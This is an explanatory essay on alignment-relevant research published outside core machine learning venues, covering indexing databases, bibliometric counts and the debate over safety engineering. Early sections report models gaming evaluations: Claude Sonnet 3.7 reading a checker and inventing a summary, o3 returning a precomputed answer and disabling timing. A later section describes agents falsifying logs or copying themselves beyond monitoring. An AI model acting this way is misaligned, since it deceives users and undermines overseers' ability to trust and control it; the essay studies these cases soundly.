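# Alignment-relevant research outside the core machine learning and safety venues

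## Alignment research, publication venues and indexing databases

AI alignment is the problem of making artificial intelligence systems do what their designers and users intend. Researchers who use that term publish mainly at a handful of large machine learning conferences, on preprint servers and on web forums. People in other fields work on related problems under other names. Control engineers use feedback to keep a machine's behaviour within set limits, and safety engineers identify the hazards in an aircraft or a reactor and show that the design controls them. Doctors and transport researchers need an AI system to behave well in a particular setting. "Alignment-relevant research" includes any of this work whose methods or findings help make an AI system do what people intend.

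No single study measures how much alignment-relevant research lies outside where safety researchers usually look. The available estimates come from bibliometrics, which measures research through publication records, citations and co-authorship. These estimates depend heavily on the analyst's choice of database and definition.

### An instruction followed and an intent missed

In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) gave language models a batch of small tasks, each described in its own text file. The prompt explained that a program would loosely check that every task had an answer in the right basic format. One file, which should have contained an article to summarise, was empty. In one run, Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 3.7 noticed the empty file, opened the checking program, saw that it checked only the format,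 and made up a summary, which passed. The paper calls this specification gaming, meaning an action that the developers or users did not intend but that scores highly on the evaluation.

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a model taking a shortcut that is hard to explain as a misunderstanding of the request, though misunderstanding may explain some other cases. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, asked OpenAI's o3 to write a fast program for a graphics chip. The code o3 wrote found the correct answer that the scoring system had already computed, returned it, and disabled part of the timing. When METR asked whether the plan adhered to the user's intention, o3 answered "no" ten times out of ten, though on some other tasks it reliably said its shortcuts were fine. Gui's *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) found that newer models still take such shortcuts. Nearly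 all the coding models in a late-2026 test looked for an existing answer when the task was hard.

### The AI safety community and its venues

The AI safety community consists of the researchers, organisations, funders and forums whose stated purpose is AI safety or alignment. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues treat it as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge, and study it through its web forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, much of the research happens inside AI companies or at non-profits such as Apollo Research, Redwood Research and METR. Newcomers train on programmes such as MATS, which pairs them with mentors. The best-known funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which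 is also Transformer's main funder.

Speed is a major reason these researchers publish where they do. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which at the frontier is "like three years in the rest of the world". So researchers post preprints, which are papers not yet peer reviewed, or write directly on the forums LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, once collected the reasons safety researchers outside universities give for skipping even the machine learning conferences, including "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me."

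The core venues are these forums and preprint servers together with the main conferences. Silva and Oduro (2026) give a convenient list of ten conferences in *Whose Safety?*. Four cover machine learning or AI generally (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and AAAI), three cover language processing (ACL, EMNLP and NAACL), and three cover ethics and society (FAccT, AIES and EAAMO). Between 2020 and 2025 they accepted 69,290 papers with usable abstracts, only 2.5% of them at the ethics conferences. Silva and Oduro justify including the machine learning and language conferences by stating that these host most peer-reviewed technical safety work. This may well be right, but counting papers at only these ten conferences cannot test it.

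Venues outside the core machine learning and safety group differ in their readers, review criteria and schedules. An engineering journal such as *IEEE Transactions on Automatic Control* has readers who design physical systems. Its reviewers tend to want a proof that the system stays stable or within its limits, whereas a machine learning reviewer would look first for experiments on standard benchmarks. Authors can submit to the journal at any time of year, and a paper may go through several rounds of revision, while the large machine learning conferences have fixed deadlines and decide within months. Applied venues, which are the journals and conferences of fields such as medicine or education, have practitioners among their readers. Their reviewers care whether a system works on patients or pupils, and may care little whether the method is new.

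Regional venues serve one country, region or language. *Eleven Years of BRACIS* (2026) studies one such venue, the Brazilian Conference on Intelligent Systems, from 2015 to 2025, including its Portuguese-language research and how often its authors return. BRACIS is an AI conference, so its subject matter is much closer to that of NeurIPS than a control journal's is.

### What a database records and what it admits

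An indexing database is a searchable catalogue of publications and their citations. For most papers, it lists the title, abstract, year, venue, authors, the authors' organisations and countries, and links to the works that cite the paper. These records are often incomplete. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, combines several catalogues into a corpus of more than 280 million articles. According to ETO's *Documentation*, about half of these articles have no abstract, a quarter have no venue and a fifth have no author.

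A single paper can also exist in several copies, such as a preprint, a journal version and a manuscript in a university repository. OpenAlex, a free catalogue of over 320 million works, merges these copies into one work, according to its *Works Overview*. It matches them by a shared identifier where there is one and otherwise by comparing titles and author names. Whoever compiles the data must then choose which copy determines the paper's venue. When its sources list more than one venue, ETO keeps the name that comes last alphabetically, so a paper posted on the preprint server arXiv and later published in the journal *AI and Ethics* would count as an arXiv paper.

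Scopus, owned by the publisher Elsevier, selects whole journals rather than individual papers. Elsevier's *Content policy and selection* first requires a journal to have peer review, a registered serial number, some publication history, a public ethics statement, and titles and abstracts in English. An advisory board of outside experts then judges the journal's editorial policy, content, standing, punctuality and online availability. Standing depends partly on how often papers already in Scopus cite the journal, so a journal whose readers mostly publish elsewhere is at a disadvantage. Elsevier's *Content Selection and Advisory Board* describes local boards in China, Thailand, Russia and South Korea that screen titles from their own countries before the main board sees them. Scopus also includes preprints posted on selected servers from 2017 onward, but keeps them separate from its main collection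 and excludes them from its citation counts.

Web of Science's own staff decide which journals to index. Clarivate's *Journal evaluation process and selection criteria* lists 24 editorial quality criteria for admitting a journal and four impact criteria, judged mainly by citations, that can promote it to one of the flagship indexes. Here too, titles and abstracts must be in English, and references must be in Roman script. A regional focus can count in a journal's favour as evidence that its content matters. Clarivate's *Editorial selection process* lists a separate set of 26 criteria for conference proceedings.

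OpenAlex, by contrast, imposes no quality bar. It tracks about 255,000 journals, conference series, repositories and other sources. Its makers reason that users can filter out weak material but cannot add back work the catalogue never included. They also say that traditional indexes too often leave out excellent work merely because it is not in English or comes from the Global South. This approach also lets in predatory journals, which analysts have to deal with, for instance by restricting a search to a list of about 36,000 core sources.

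### The steps of a bibliometric study

The definition a study starts with affects which papers it can include. ETO defines AI safety research as any research focused on making AI systems perform their intended functions, with few harmful side effects, in real use. That includes work on robustness, explainability, unwanted bias, and monitoring and control. Silva and Oduro reserve the term for work on highly capable systems and the dangers of misalignment, misuse and loss of control, and put the robustness of narrow or deployed models in a separate class. A paper about a learned controller that keeps a drone inside its permitted airspace easily fits ETO's definition but probably doesn't fit Silva and Oduro's.

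Next the analyst gathers candidate papers, traditionally by querying a database. For *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) searched titles, abstracts and keywords in Web of Science and Scopus. A paper had to contain a term for AI or machine learning, a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and a word connected with some stage of a system's life, such as "design", "train" or "delete". They supplemented this with snowball sampling, starting from eleven influential papers and following citations to others.

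The alternative is to train a classifier, a program that learns to sort papers from examples. ETO's staff read the titles and abstracts of 2,806 articles and marked each as AI safety or not. Other researchers independently applied the same definition to 256 of these articles and agreed with the staff 75% of the time. ETO then wrote 83 rules, most of which matched words, venues or dates, used them to label a larger set, and trained a statistical model on those labels. Using venues in the rules is sensible for finding safety papers, but it makes a later count by venue slightly circular, since a paper's venue may have helped determine whether it was counted. Instead of training a classifier, Silva and Oduro gave a language model the definitions and instructed it to put each paper into exactly one class.

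Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh started with 2,666 papers from the databases and 117 from the snowball search, screened titles and abstracts, then full texts, and kept 383, about one in seven. They dropped papers that were not mainly about AI, papers whose stated motivation did not include a need for safe AI, and papers too tied to one application to offer general lessons. These rules are reasonable for a review of AI safety, but they make the 383 papers less suited to judging how much relevant work lies in outside venues, because a control engineer may never mention safe AI as a motive and an applied paper is meant to address one application. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that their search did not cover forum posts or most preprints.

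The last step is counting. A count by venue uses the name of the journal or conference. A count by country uses the address of each author's organisation, which is often missing. ETO, for example, has no country for 28% of the distinct organisations in its corpus. A count by citation needs some correction for age because older papers have had longer to collect citations, so ETO ranks each article against others from the same year. Even when researchers follow all these steps carefully, their totals still differ widely.

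### Precision, recall and the control engineer's paper

Precision and recall measure how well a search worked. Precision is the share of the returned papers that are relevant, and recall is the share of all the relevant papers that the search returned. Suppose a catalogue holds 100 papers, of which 20 are alignment-relevant, and a search returns 16 papers, of which 12 are relevant. Precision is 12 out of 16, or 75%, and recall is 12 out of 20, or 60%. Returning the whole catalogue would raise recall to 100% but lower precision to 20%. A search that returned only one paper, a relevant one, would have 100% precision and 5% recall.

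Recall is much harder to measure than precision, because it requires knowing about relevant papers the search missed. In practice, analysts test against a hand-labelled sample. On such a sample, ETO's classifier had a precision of 73.1% and a recall of 79.8%. If those rates hold across the whole corpus, then for every 1,000 papers the classifier selects, 731 are relevant, out of a true total of about 916. The false positives and missed papers nearly cancel, so the classifier's total is too high by less than a tenth. But about 185 relevant papers are still missing, and they may not resemble the ones the classifier found. If most of them came from control journals, the total would be about right, but the share of research in outside venues would be badly wrong.

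There is good reason to worry about control journals in particular. Imagine a paper on a learned controller for a chemical reactor. The controller chooses a heating policy $\pi$ that earns as much reward $r$ (product made, say) as possible, while the temperature $T$ must never pass a limit:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad T_t \le T_{\max} \ \text{ at every time } t.$$

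Engineers call the second half "constraint satisfaction". The constraint expresses something the designer wants that the reward leaves out. Something similar went wrong with the empty file, where an answer nobody wanted could get a high score. A constraint helps only if the designer can write it down, and whether that is possible for a language model is a separate question. The paper might be titled "Constraint satisfaction in learning-based control of nonlinear systems", and its abstract might use the terms "stability" and "feasibility" throughout, so a search for "AI safety" would not find it.

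The broader query does better. The papers that Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh kept include a cluster on safe reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error without breaking set limits. They link the cluster to control theory and list constraint satisfaction among its concerns. The query found those papers because they also contained a word like "safe" or "robust", but it would miss the reactor paper, which has no such word. Adding "constraint satisfaction" to the query would find the reactor paper but also return irrelevant ones, since computer scientists use the same phrase for problems such as school timetabling.

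### Outside topics, outside authors and outside venues

The reactor paper has an outside topic because its subject is not called AI safety or alignment, but if its author presents it at NeurIPS, it has still appeared in a core venue. An outside author is someone who does not belong to the AI safety community, even if they write explicitly about alignment and publish at ICML. Whether a venue is outside depends only on where the paper was published. If a researcher at Redwood Research published a paper on monitoring language models in a reliability engineering journal, the venue would be outside, but the author and topic would not.

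Counting papers by country adds to the confusion. When a computer scientist in São Paulo publishes a paper at ICML, Brazil's total rises by one, but the output of Brazilian journals and conferences does not change. A rise in Brazil's total is therefore not evidence of how much Brazilian venues are publishing.

Databases record a paper's topic, authors, affiliations and venue separately. OpenAlex's *How it's built* describes a different process for each. One program uses the title and abstract to assign topics, another groups name strings such as "J. Smith" and "John A. Smith" into one person, a third matches addresses to institutions and countries, and the venue comes from the record of where the work appeared. Researchers can therefore count any one of these without learning anything about the others. No field records membership of the AI safety community, so an analyst who wants to count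 outside authors has to infer it from employers, co-authors or citations.

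## Three views of the work outside the core venues

Researchers disagree about how much the AI safety community loses by giving little attention to related work outside it, though hardly anyone denies that such work exists. Some engineers and philosophers think it loses a lot, and that the loss already shows in how AI researchers argue that a model is safe. Some alignment researchers answer that engineering methods need conditions that advanced AI will not meet, so it is reasonable to read selectively. A newer argument is based on who writes the papers. Most recent AI safety papers at the big conferences have no known link to the organisations that built the field, which suggests putting effort into making that work better and more relevant.

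### Neglect and its costs

Englander (2020) made an early version of the complaint in *Key Issues In Near-Term AI Safety Research*, a talk posted on the AI Alignment Forum. Englander kept meeting AI safety researchers who knew the related work in computer science but not in "assured autonomy", a community that tests and verifies autonomous machines and overlaps heavily with safety engineering. Englander called this community much larger and more established than AI safety, and said that the two had barely acknowledged each other until recently.

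A month later, Francis Rhys Ward's *A tale of two research communities* (2020), from the University of York, compared how assurance engineers and AI safety researchers work. Assurance engineers set requirements for a system and gather evidence that it meets them. AI safety researchers start from the worry that nobody can write down everything people care about. Ward repeated an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which a robot sent to fetch coffee disables anyone who tries to switch it off, because it can't fetch coffee while it is off. Ward thought assurance engineers could learn from such problems and that their methods might help solve them. Neither Ward nor Englander counted papers, so the claim about size is an informed impression.

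*AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) gives a much fuller argument. Dobbe, of Delft University of Technology, wrote it in reply to the International AI Safety Report, a survey by 96 experts published a week earlier. It draws on system safety, a tradition within safety engineering whose best-known figure is Nancy Leveson of MIT. It starts from the premise that safety is a property of a whole system, including the people who operate and manage the machine. Boeing's 737 MAX crashes are a common example. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute, summarising an earlier chapter by Dobbe, lists among the causes a culture of concealment at Boeing, conflicts of interest with the authorities, and the company's influence over its own oversight, none of which would have shown up in a test of the flight software alone.

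Dobbe then separates safety from reliability, which a single component can have. A very accurate facial recognition system may work perfectly for someone who uses it to persecute people, so reliability is not enough for safety. It isn't always necessary either, because pilots can handle errors in weather models by getting updated measurements and training for sudden changes. The International AI Safety Report defines safety mainly by a system's outputs, and concludes that no current method reliably prevents even overtly unsafe outputs. Dobbe considers this a finding about reliability that the field has mistaken for one about safety. The report recommends system safety approaches, but its executive summary leaves them out.

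This argument establishes that testing a model cannot settle whether a deployed system is safe, but it is less helpful to someone who has to make a general-purpose model safer. In system safety, requirements come from the setting in which people will use a system, and a general-purpose model has no fixed setting. Dobbe accepts this, calls "safe general-purpose AI" an oxymoron, and suggests that many safety-critical settings should use simpler systems instead. Companies are releasing general-purpose models anyway, so this advice leaves much of the problem unsolved.

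*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) provides evidence of an actual loss. It examines safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given setting. The British nuclear industry adopted them in 1965. Anthropic and Google DeepMind now include them in their safety frameworks, and the UK's AI Security Institute made them a research priority in 2024. The paper argues that AI researchers took the name and left out much of the practice. An aircraft engine is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, and the tests before release are only one part of the argument for its safety. Safety cases for AI tend to be made when a model is ready for release, on the grounds that the tests found nothing dangerous.

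Feakins and colleagues also trace one mistake from paper to paper. An influential early paper by Clymer and colleagues briefly suggested that reviewers examine a "risk case", which sets out the dangers, alongside the safety case. The International AI Safety Report cited the suggestion. But the British Ministry of Defence had already considered and rejected risk cases, and the inventors of risk cases had meant them to replace safety cases, not accompany them. Other AI researchers have since dismissed safety cases, arguing that they let a developer stop testing once it has one convincing argument. No safety engineer would accept that description, and Feakins and colleagues think the AI versions of safety cases may have caused the misunderstanding.

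These are errors in arguments, and nobody has shown that a company released a more dangerous model because of them. They also complicate the charge of neglect, because every AI safety case paper that Feakins and colleagues surveyed draws on the engineering literature in some way. The researchers had read too little of that literature or misread it.

Safety engineers also encounter problems like Claude's made-up summary in their own work. Someone who writes requirements for a delivery drone has to assume it will satisfy the wording in the least helpful way, and so has to spell out things a human pilot would take for granted. If the failure is the same and mainly the vocabulary differs, alignment researchers could save themselves work by reading about what engineers have already tried.

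In *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, Kasirzadeh (2025), who co-wrote the review *AI Safety for Everyone*, points out that aviation, nuclear power, medicines and cybersecurity each developed their own safety science, yet all of them build in redundancy, monitor continuously and revise their rules as evidence comes in. Kasirzadeh argues that treating AI as an exception would mean repeating mistakes these fields have already learned from. To the objection that today's fixes will not work on a superintelligent system, Kasirzadeh replies that airworthiness rules grew out of crude early inspections through decades of learning from failures.

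### The case for reading selectively

Joshua Achiam of OpenAI put the complaint more bluntly in 2021, calling the rejection of other fields' safety practices "one of the dumbest mistakes" that very smart people had ever made. *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* answered the complaint directly in 2026. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with roughly the full range of human abilities.) Its author, an alignment researcher, spent six years as a physicist at an engineering firm where colleagues built missile guidance systems and a sensor that had to work inside the sun's corona.

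According to this researcher, engineering of that kind needs an exact specification of what the device should do and the conditions it will face, and an understanding of the device good enough to predict test results numerically. A sensor's specification, for example, might require one measurement every few milliseconds, with noise and drift below set limits. But an AGI that founded and ran a company as Jeff Bezos did would be valuable because it did things that nobody had specified. In 1994 nobody, including Bezos, could have specified how to run a cloud computing business, because the idea didn't exist.

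A commenter on the post argues that Leveson's methods, which look for system states that could lead to an accident, require specifying only the forbidden outcomes. The researcher replies that if the AGI obeys the letter of a list of prohibitions, it will find loopholes however long the list is. If it obeys the spirit, the single item "Don't do bad things" would work just as well. In both cases the difficulty lies in the AGI's motives, which a longer document doesn't change.

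That answer assumes that the AGI itself interprets the list. An engineer can also enforce a limit from outside, for example with a separate switch that cuts the heating when a reactor gets too hot. The switch works because the reactor cannot tamper with it. *Engineering a safer world* (2026), which takes its title from a book by Leveson, explains why this may fail with AI. Its author used Leveson's framework at the AI Security Institute in 2024 to model how people might lose control of AI, and still recommends it. The framework treats each overseer as a controller that must sense what is happening, understand it, decide and act. A company that runs an AI agent relies mostly on logs to see what the agent is doing. The agent could falsify the logs, or copy itself to a machine that nobody is monitoring. More capable systems might lobby the regulator. The author argues that because AI can "act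 back" on its overseers in this way, controlling it may become a problem of security against an adversary.

Engineers have usually kept safety and security separate, as Feakins and colleagues note in their criticism of the idea of a "national security safety case". This separation limits what accident analysis can offer, but it is a poor reason to ignore all outside work, because computer security researchers have their own conferences and decades of experience with adversaries.

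The former physicist doesn't dismiss engineering either. The solar sensor had to work the first time it entered the corona, and it did. An AGI with an opportunity to take power permanently would also have to behave well the first time. For that reason the former physicist calls rigorous engineering the bare minimum, which would make the task "very difficult" instead of "hopeless". Kasirzadeh's example of aviation history seems weaker here, because investigators can learn from a plane crash, but an AGI catastrophe might leave nobody to investigate it. The former physicist wants the same rigour as Kasirzadeh, but admits to not knowing how anyone could apply it to an AGI's motives.

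Some evidence from engineering supports selective reading. In a 2024 message to the System Safety mailing list, *Stuart Russell on AI Safety ... "I don't know"*, the writer complained that of the people he knew in AI standards work, perhaps one or two had any experience with AI before they started. He compared them to people who explain how to build compilers without knowing how to parse a formal language. He was describing only his own acquaintances, but other engineers admit to a related gap. According to a University of York blog post on generative AI (2026), nobody understands the technology as deeply as people understood earlier computer systems. Feakins and colleagues expect many of their field's quantitative methods to work poorly on it.

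Researchers also have too little time to read most of the literature, so a group can reasonably specialise. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, a count of conference papers published in 2026, found 999 safety papers at two conferences that year. Reading one every working day would take about four years. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, for example, divides the risks into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks, and concentrates on the first two. It gives less attention to mistakes, probably the category closest to what safety engineers usually study.

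*Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) expresses doubt that an approach with no signs of working on current models will succeed on future ones. The remark isn't about outside venues, but a busy reader could apply it to them as a filter and skip any control method that nobody has tried on a language model. Someone has to read about a method before trying it, so this filter could exclude a good idea in an engineering journal simply because no one who works on language models has seen it. Lack of time is also a weaker reason to skip these papers than it was. For the 2026 count, a language model read the titles and abstracts of 55,794 papers, so finding candidates now takes little effort, though judging an unfamiliar proof still takes an expert's time.

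### Growth outside the safety organisations

The 2026 count also covered who was writing the safety papers. The analysts searched each paper's affiliations and acknowledgements for names on a list of known safety organisations, training programmes and funders. They found such a link in 5 of 9 safety papers in 2019 and in 150 of 954, or about 16%, in 2026. They estimate that they missed around a tenth of the affiliations, which would hardly change the result. The established organisations publish more every year, but people outside them account for most of the growth. The analysts conclude that the community should put more effort into improving the quality and relevance of existing researchers' work, and not only into increasing the number of papers and researchers.

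*A genealogy of AI safety* (2026) makes the related observation that successful safety ideas tend to leave the field. Its example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. The technique was once a safety topic but became standard practice. By the post's measure, preprints on it rose from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025 as this happened. If other useful ideas spread in the same way, the safety community's effect on ordinary machine learning may matter more than its own papers.

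The count covers only three core conferences, so it shows growth among outside authors but does not measure growth in outside venues. A missing affiliation is also weak evidence that someone is an outsider, since a doctoral student who reads the Alignment Forum every day may have no tie to any organisation on the list.

A plan to make other people's research more relevant to extreme risks is also hard to carry out, because it depends on recognising relevance. The analysts considered scoring each paper's relevance to these risks but decided against it, because language models did this badly and even human judgements could conflict. The plan also depends on reading the research, so anyone who adopts it still has to decide how widely to read.

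### Whether AI safety is a branch of safety engineering

Much of this argument depends on what kind of field AI safety is. In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) consider the claim that AI safety is a branch of safety engineering, which they call the Engineering Conception. They set aside the modest version, that AI researchers should learn from engineers. In the stronger version, safety engineering has distinctive methods, such as identifying hazards and estimating how likely they are, and work belongs to AI safety to the extent that it applies those methods to AI. Plenty of current research meets this standard, since studying badly specified rewards, for instance, is a way of identifying hazards.

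They object that the test excludes research that plainly belongs. Their examples include theoretical work on whether intelligent agents would tend to seek power, philosophical work on what alignment means, and proposals to license models according to the computing power used in training. They add that harms from autonomous AI agents have no analogue in traditional safety engineering. They prefer to count any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, whatever its discipline, and to set priorities by how much harm each project is likely to prevent.

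This is persuasive as a criticism of a definition, at least for the theoretical work. Excluding governance is more doubtful, because Leveson's system safety, on which Dobbe relies, explicitly covers law, management and politics. Engineers have not settled how far their own field extends, either. Habli and McDermid (2024), in *AI Safety*, ask whether it can realistically stretch to the moral, social and economic harms of AI. Harding and Kirk-Giannini assert in a single sentence that autonomous agents lack an analogue, but *Engineering a safer world* found Leveson's framework useful for that problem.

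Harding and Kirk-Giannini's proposal to rank projects purely by the harm they prevent works best if people can judge every project on its merits, and nobody has time to do that for several literatures at once. Readers need shortcuts, and a paper's discipline or venue is a common one. Harding and Kirk-Giannini stress that a field's boundaries shape what its members read and whom they work with, so good work can go unjudged for years if those boundaries are badly drawn.

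### The questions in dispute

People who hold these views could settle much of their disagreement by answering five questions.

- What counts as alignment-relevant research? Two people with different definitions can agree about every paper they discuss and still disagree about the size of the neglect.
- How much of it appears outside the core venues? If there is very little, ignoring it cannot cost much, even if Dobbe is right about safety.
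- Does it carry over to language models? Selective reading is easiest to defend if the methods fail without an exact specification, or fail against a system that can interfere with its overseers.
- Is it sound? The complaint on the mailing list suggests that some engineers write about AI without understanding it. A large but poor literature would be a good reason to stay away.
- Do safety researchers already find it? Colleagues and citations may bring the best outside papers to their attention, in which case the neglect is smaller than it looks from the venues alone.

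## How many papers there are and why the counts differ

Published counts of AI safety papers range from a few hundred to more than 50,000, mostly because their definitions and sources differ.

The smaller counts start from what alignment researchers write and read. *Understanding AI alignment research* (2022) collected 707 papers from arXiv, 372 full-length manuscripts from elsewhere, and 2,138 posts from the Alignment Forum. ETO's counts are much larger. *The state of global AI safety research* estimated about 30,000 articles for 2017 to 2022, and its follow-up, *Still a drop in the bucket*, estimated about 45,000 for 2018 to 2023, or about 2% of all AI research. Newer country figures in ETO's Research Almanac, an online collection of research statistics, imply roughly 56,000 for 2019 to 2024. The conference counts fall in between. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards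 Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, searched twelve conferences for safety and ethics papers, while Silva and Oduro covered ten and the 2026 count covered three.

| Count | Definition of safety | Source of papers | Years | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Understanding AI alignment research* | Alignment, as its own community sees it | arXiv, the Alignment Forum, blogs and other sites | Up to 2022 | 707 arXiv papers, 2,138 forum posts |
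| Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh | A stated need for safe AI, with general lessons | Web of Science, Scopus and followed citations | Up to November 2023 | 383 of 2,783 candidates |
| Silva and Oduro | Narrow: misalignment, misuse and loss of control in highly capable systems | Ten conferences | 2020–2025 | 2,182 of 69,290 |
| The 2026 count | Narrow: much the same | ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS | 2019–2026 | 2,328 of 55,794 |
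| Roytburg and Miller | Broad: also robustness, verification and explainability | Twelve conferences | 2020–2025 | 2,874 of 102,329 |
| ETO | Very broad: AI that works as intended in real use | A merged corpus of journals, conferences and preprints | 2018–2023 | About 45,000 |
| ETO, from country shares | Very broad: the same | The same corpus, updated | 2019–2024 | About 56,000 |

### How ETO arrived at 45,000

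ETO counts an article only if it passes two classifiers. One identifies articles about AI. According to ETO's documentation, its staff trained this classifier on arXiv, where authors tag their own papers by subject, and ran it on every article since 2010 with an English title or abstract. This could greatly affect how much engineering research is counted. A paper about a learned controller for a chemical reactor may look more like arXiv's control papers than its AI papers, in which case it is excluded, however relevant it is to safety.

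The other classifier identifies articles about safety and was built from 2,806 hand-labelled papers and 83 rules. Most rules matched words, venues or dates, but 14 relied on groups of papers with similar wording. ETO kept a rule only if it was right at least 74% of the time on a development set. About five rules applied to the average paper, and rules conflicted for roughly one paper in ten.

ETO's definition is broad, but it does not cover everything the narrower ones do. It includes research on testing AI systems where people use them, training users, and coordination between people and machines, all of which suits engineering and applied journals. It usually excludes research agendas and is less likely to include papers whose main contribution is to reframe a problem. Alignment researchers write many of both, so ETO's 45,000 articles probably omit some work that those researchers would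 count first.

Correcting the total for the classifier's precision of 73.1% and recall of 79.8%, which ETO measured on a set of test papers, gives:

$$45{,}000 \times \frac{0.731}{0.798} \approx 41{,}200$$

The correction is small, but it assumes that the classifier performs as well on the whole corpus as it did on the test papers, and the two collections are very different.

### False positives in a large corpus

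A classifier's precision depends on how common relevant papers are in the collection. In a collection of a million AI papers of which 2%, or 20,000, are relevant, a classifier with a recall of 80% correctly accepts 16,000. If it also accepts 1% of the 980,000 irrelevant papers, it adds 9,800 false positives, and its precision is 16,000 out of 25,800, or 62%. With a false-positive rate of 5%, it adds 49,000 and precision falls to 25%. In a collection where 30% of the papers are relevant, the same recall and 5% false-positive rate would give a precision of 87%.

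ETO picked its hand-labelled papers partly from conferences, workshops and repositories known for safety work, so relevant papers were far more common among them than in AI research generally. ETO reports F1 scores, which combine precision and recall. The F1 score is 76.3% for safety papers and 82.5% when averaged over safety and other papers, so it must be 88.7% for the other papers. ETO's published scores imply that about 31% of the labelled test papers were about safety, and that the classifier wrongly labelled about 13% of the rest as safety papers.

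The false positive rate cannot be 13% across the whole corpus, because the classifier accepts only about 2% of all AI articles. Most AI papers are plainly about something else, while the test papers presumably included many borderline cases. The rate must therefore be much lower on the full corpus, but it applies to far more papers.

If 45,000 articles are 2% of AI research, there are about 2.25 million AI articles. If the classifier wrongly accepts one in a hundred irrelevant articles and its recall stays at 79.8%, the true number of safety articles is about 28,600. At one in a thousand, it is about 53,600. The corrected figure of 41,200 is right only if the rate is about one in 180, and ETO's documentation gives no measurement for the full corpus that would favor any of these rates. Reading a random sample of a few hundred accepted articles by hand would narrow the range considerably.

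The hand labels are also less reliable than they seem from the 75% agreement between readers. If the 256 papers that two people labelled had the same mix as the test papers, and both readers had called 31% of them safety papers at random, they would have agreed 57% of the time, only 18 percentage points less than they did after reading the abstracts. The disagreement reflects a vague concept more than careless readers, since ETO rewrote and retested its definition several times. It also limits how accurate any classifier trained on those labels can be shown to be.

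In one of the earliest counts, *AI safety: state of the field through quantitative lens* (2020), Juric, Sandic and Brcic tried to avoid false positives. They wrote separate searches for eleven topics, such as value alignment and safe exploration. They adjusted each search in Scopus until about 90% of a sample of its results were relevant, then ran the same searches in Web of Science and Google Scholar. This controls precision but does not measure recall, the share of relevant papers that the searches found. They dropped verification, which means showing that a system meets its specification, because they found no search that was precise enough. Engineers do a great deal of verification, so insisting on precision removed a topic on which outside venues have much to offer.

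### Changes in the database

ETO's totals can also change for reasons unrelated to how much people publish. When ETO moved its six-year window forward by one year, dropping 2017 and adding 2023, the total rose by about 15,000. Some of that rise surely reflects more publishing, since ETO reports an especially large jump in 2023. The literature is young in other databases too. *Global trends and governance insights in AI safety* (Azmi, Abdul Rahim and Hassan, 2025) found that 82% of the publications it retrieved from Scopus had appeared in the last five years.

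But the catalogue behind ETO's totals has also changed. *Identifying Emerging Technologies in Research*, from CSET, the Georgetown centre that runs ETO, lists six databases in the corpus, including Web of Science. ETO's current documentation lists five and omits Web of Science. OpenAlex and the other remaining databases hold many of the same papers, so the loss may be slight, but totals from different updates are not strictly comparable. ETO also warns that data for its two most recent years may be materially incomplete, which would make the latest growth look smaller than it is.

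Two totals can be nearly equal even when they cover different papers. ETO's *Who cares about trust?* found 29,858 articles in eighteen clusters of research on "trustworthy AI", almost the same as ETO's total for AI safety at the time. The clusters come from the Map of Science, a tool that groups papers by their citations. Toner and Acharya (2022) had used the same tool earlier in *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*. Privacy is prominent in the trustworthy AI clusters, but ETO's definition of AI safety leaves out most work on privacy-preserving machine learning. The near match is weak evidence that 30,000 was the right size for either field.

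### The 383 papers in *AI Safety for Everyone*

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh reviewed which risks AI safety research addresses over the life of a system and which remedies it proposes. Their review is much smaller than ETO's corpus because people read the papers. Their search, which closed on 1 November 2023, required a paper to mention some stage of a system's life. This requirement excludes few AI papers, because the permitted words include "model", "data" and "system", and nearly all AI abstracts contain at least one of these.

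For such a loose query, 2,666 results after removing duplicates is surprisingly few, and Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh do not explain why.

A program mapped which terms appeared together in the titles and abstracts of the 383 papers in the review, and the terms formed four clusters. The largest covers the motives for the research, with terms related to trust, accountability, health and society. Another covers safe reinforcement learning, mostly in simulated environments. A third covers accuracy and resistance to noise in supervised learning, often for older methods such as support vector machines and random forests. The fourth covers adversarial attacks, in which someone designs an input to make a system fail.

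Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh also sorted the papers into eight types of risk. From the most to the least common, they are:

| Risk | Typical subject |
|---|---|
| Noise and outliers | Classifiers that fail on mislabelled, corrupted or unusual data |
| Lack of monitoring | Systems whose workings people cannot inspect |
| System misspecification | Wrong requirements, poor modelling choices, and models that adapt too slowly when requirements change |
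| Lack of control enforcement | Agents whose goals differ from what people want |
| Unsafe exploration | Agents that break limits while they are learning |
| Adversarial attacks | Inputs or training data designed to cause failures |
| Non-stationary distributions | Conditions that change after training |
| Undesirable behaviour | Agents that alter themselves, resist correction or tamper with their own reward |

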